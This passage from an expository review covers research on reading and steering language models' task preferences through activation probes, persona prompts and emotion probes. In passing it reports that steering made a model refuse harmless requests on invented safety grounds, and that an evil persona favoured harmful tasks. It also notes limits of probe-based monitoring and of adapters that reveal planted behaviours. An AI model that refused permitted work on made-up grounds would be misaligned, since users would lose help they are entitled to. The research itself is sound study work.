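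The same problem affects attempts to improve self-reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single add-on that makes many models state their own planted behaviours, and tests it on models not used in the training. Such an add-on could succeed by learning to detect the strong traces that narrow training leaves. To show that it works on ordinary preferences, we would need to compare what a model says when using the add-on with the choices it makes when nothing has been planted.

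### Predicting choices from activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a preference can be detected in these activations. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

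Next they gave the model one task at a time and recorded its activations $x$ around the marker that closes the user's message. From these they trained a probe to predict the utility:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights $w$ also define a direction in activation space, and moving along it raises the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector.

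The probe's predicted utilities had a correlation with the fitted utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks left out of training. When an entire topic was left out, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

These correlations don't yet show that the probe reads a preference. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are harmful, their utilities average 4 points below the rest, and utilities within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A probe that only recognised harm would reach a correlation of 0.77 with no information about which harmless tasks the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues found that leaving out the main set of harmful requests barely changed the direction of Gemma's preference vector, so harm alone is not the explanation. But topic, difficulty or length could raise the correlation in the same way.

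To test this, they trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers describing its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted utilities better than the encoder probe did, and their advantage grew on unfamiliar topics. This helps but doesn't settle the question, because a larger model may represent the tasks in more detail than the encoder does. A better test keeps the task the same and changes the model's preference for it.

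### The same task under another persona

When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for cheese tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In a subtler version, they put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt and varied only one sentence, which might express either fascination or boredom with certain talks. Of 50 tasks, the matching one had the largest score increase in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

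One test used an evil persona named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics and wrote an answer to each request in the model's turn. They then subtracted the harmless version's score from the harmful version's score.

| Harmful minus harmless score on Gemma | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
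| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the default persona, harmful tasks scored far lower, but under the evil persona the same tasks scored higher. The encoder also read the persona prompt, and its gap shrank by about two thirds but never changed sign. A prompt for another persona that claims to have experiences didn't reverse the probe's sign either.

Gilg and colleagues found this clean reversal only on Gemma, and only when they read the activations after the model's answer. When they read them at the end of the user's message on Gemma, or at either point on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not change sign. The evidence that the score depends on the persona is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

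The probe also separated true statements from false ones, and on Gemma a compulsive liar persona reversed that difference too. So the preference vector may track something broader than a liking for tasks, perhaps whether text is right or fitting for the character speaking.

### From prediction to control

A probe can pick up a signal that the model never uses. To test whether Gemma uses this one, Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the preference vector to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other, in both orders. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the share of choices going to the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large hardly depends on the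 exact limit.

Steering failed on Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs. Steering at a similar strength moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, and much stronger steering moved them by at most 17. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make this simple kind of steering less effective.

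Removing the preference vector from Gemma left its choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, up to a quarter of them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that enough other directions carry the information for the model to choose the same way without this one. The preference vector is therefore one way to influence Gemma's choices, but it would be wrong to call it the place where the model stores its preferences.

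In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice about 84% of the time in a sample of 200 prompts. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still reversed about 31% of the time. The activations just before the model answers evidently store, in part, which position to pick, regardless of the task there.

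### Whose preference the probe measures

With no persona in the prompt, the utilities belong to the default assistant. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.975. Other personas had very different rankings, as the role-play view predicts. A further question is whether the model uses the same internal mechanisms for all of them.

Gilg and colleagues compared the assistant with six prompted personas on Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe trained on the assistant's preferences nevertheless made predictions that correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's choices. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should have done slightly worse than chance. For all 42 combinations of training persona and tested persona, the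 probe did better than the similarity of the two rankings would suggest. Steering with the assistant's preference vector also worked on all six personas, moving choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

So the personas share some mechanisms, but a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation. Probes also remained biased towards the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one non-assistant persona to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. Someone who used a probe trained on the assistant to monitor a model that had taken on another persona might mostly measure the assistant's preferences.

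They also looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the personas, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, but found no clear sign of one. After they accounted for the two personas involved, the leftover predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

It is less clear whether probes transfer when training creates the persona. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model also worked on 11 characters that other researchers had trained into copies of the model. On Qwen, Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona and found almost no transfer between it and the ordinary model in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). This may be because larger models keep the preferences of different personas more separate, but the two tests also used different characters and training.

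### Preference or obedience?

A prompt that describes an evil man is in effect an instruction to behave like him. The probe might therefore track how well a task fits that instruction rather than what the model prefers, which would explain the reversal under Damien Kross.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The probe learned from choices made with no persona prompt, and on Llama it transferred to characters that had no prompt either. Steering could also make the evil persona choose a helpful task over a harmful one. If the preference vector only increased obedience to the prompt, adding it should have pushed the evil persona towards harm whichever task it was added to. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message made little difference, and steering still moved the choice rate from 10% to 90%.

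Steering in open conversation gives more mixed evidence. It raised a judge's rating of how evil the evil persona was from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1, while the assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale. A vector that strengthens obedience to the persona would have this effect. But steering also changed the assistant, which had no persona prompt to obey, in ways that don't look like obedience. Steered in one direction, it refused harmless requests on invented safety grounds, and in the other, it turned down work as beneath it.

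The simple version of the obedience explanation is therefore probably wrong. A more careful version is still possible, in which the vector marks a task as the one the model is supposed to do. Adding that mark to a helpful task would make even an evil persona pick it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

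Prompts with mixed motives come closest to separating the two. These prompts described a love of one thing and a dislike of another, and the task combined both, as in a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated with changes in the model's choices (0.88), though no instruction in the prompt specified which motive should take priority. A more direct test would be to tell the model that it loves cheese but must avoid cheese tasks today. If the score for those tasks stayed high while the model avoided them, the probe would be tracking something like liking. If the score fell along with the choices, the probe would be tracking what the model is about to do or has been told to do.

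### Emotion probes and preferred tasks

Anthropic looked for a link between preferences and representations of emotion in four Claude models, including Mythos Preview. It built emotion probes from stories in which characters feel a particular emotion, and read them just before the model began its answer to a task. It then compared the readings with the task's Elo score, which came from choices between tasks that the model had to carry out. The scores therefore reflect revealed preferences rather than stated ones.

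For Mythos Preview, the emotions most closely linked to preferred tasks were "awestruck" (a correlation of 0.50), "amazed" (0.49) and "infatuated" (0.47). Those most closely linked to tasks it avoided were "indifferent" (−0.61), "resigned" and "docile" (both −0.54). Other results don't support the conclusion that the model feels good about the tasks it picks. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most closely linked to preferred tasks. Across the four models, the scores were consistently related to arousal, meaning how intense an emotion is (0.35 to 0.43), while their relation to valence, meaning how pleasant it is, ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic's overview cites valence among its reasons for slightly more confidence in the model's self-reports, although the detailed results provide better support for citing arousal.

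Even the link with arousal may come from the content of the tasks. The probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and many of the preferred tasks involve people in difficult situations. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, "desperate" became the emotion most closely linked to the ranking, and it fits the user better than the model. Anthropic could check this with a text encoder, as Gilg and colleagues did, or with a persona that dislikes emergencies. If the probe readings stayed just as high for tasks the persona avoided, they would reflect the content of the tasks.

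Outside critics question whether "emotion" is the right word. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the 171 emotion representations Anthropic earlier found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence what the model writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Anthropic takes the readings only as evidence about computation and does not claim that Claude feels anything.

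For the study of preferences, the name matters less than whether the representations affect what the model chooses. Anthropic reports that steering with them can shift preferences as one would expect from the emotion. That is better evidence than the correlations, but the experiments on Gemma are a reason for some caution. The model may hardly need a direction when it chooses without steering, even if steering with that direction can push its choice almost anywhere.
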